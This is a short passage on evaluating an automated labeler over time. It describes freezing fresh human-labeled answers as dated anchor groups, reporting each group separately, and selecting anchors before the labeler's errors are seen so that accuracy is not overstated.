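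The fresh labels can also become anchors. Once people have labeled 50 answers from the third round, the team can freeze them as a dated group and run every later labeler on them. After ten rounds, the team would have the original 500 anchors and another 500 that follow the changes in the stream. It should report each group separately so that a new group can't change the score of an old one.

The developer will also want to train on those fresh labels, because they show where the labeler is failing on current requests. The developer therefore has to choose which answers to reserve as anchors before anyone sees the labeler's mistakes on them. Training on the failures and reserving the rest would produce anchors that overstate the labeler's accuracy.
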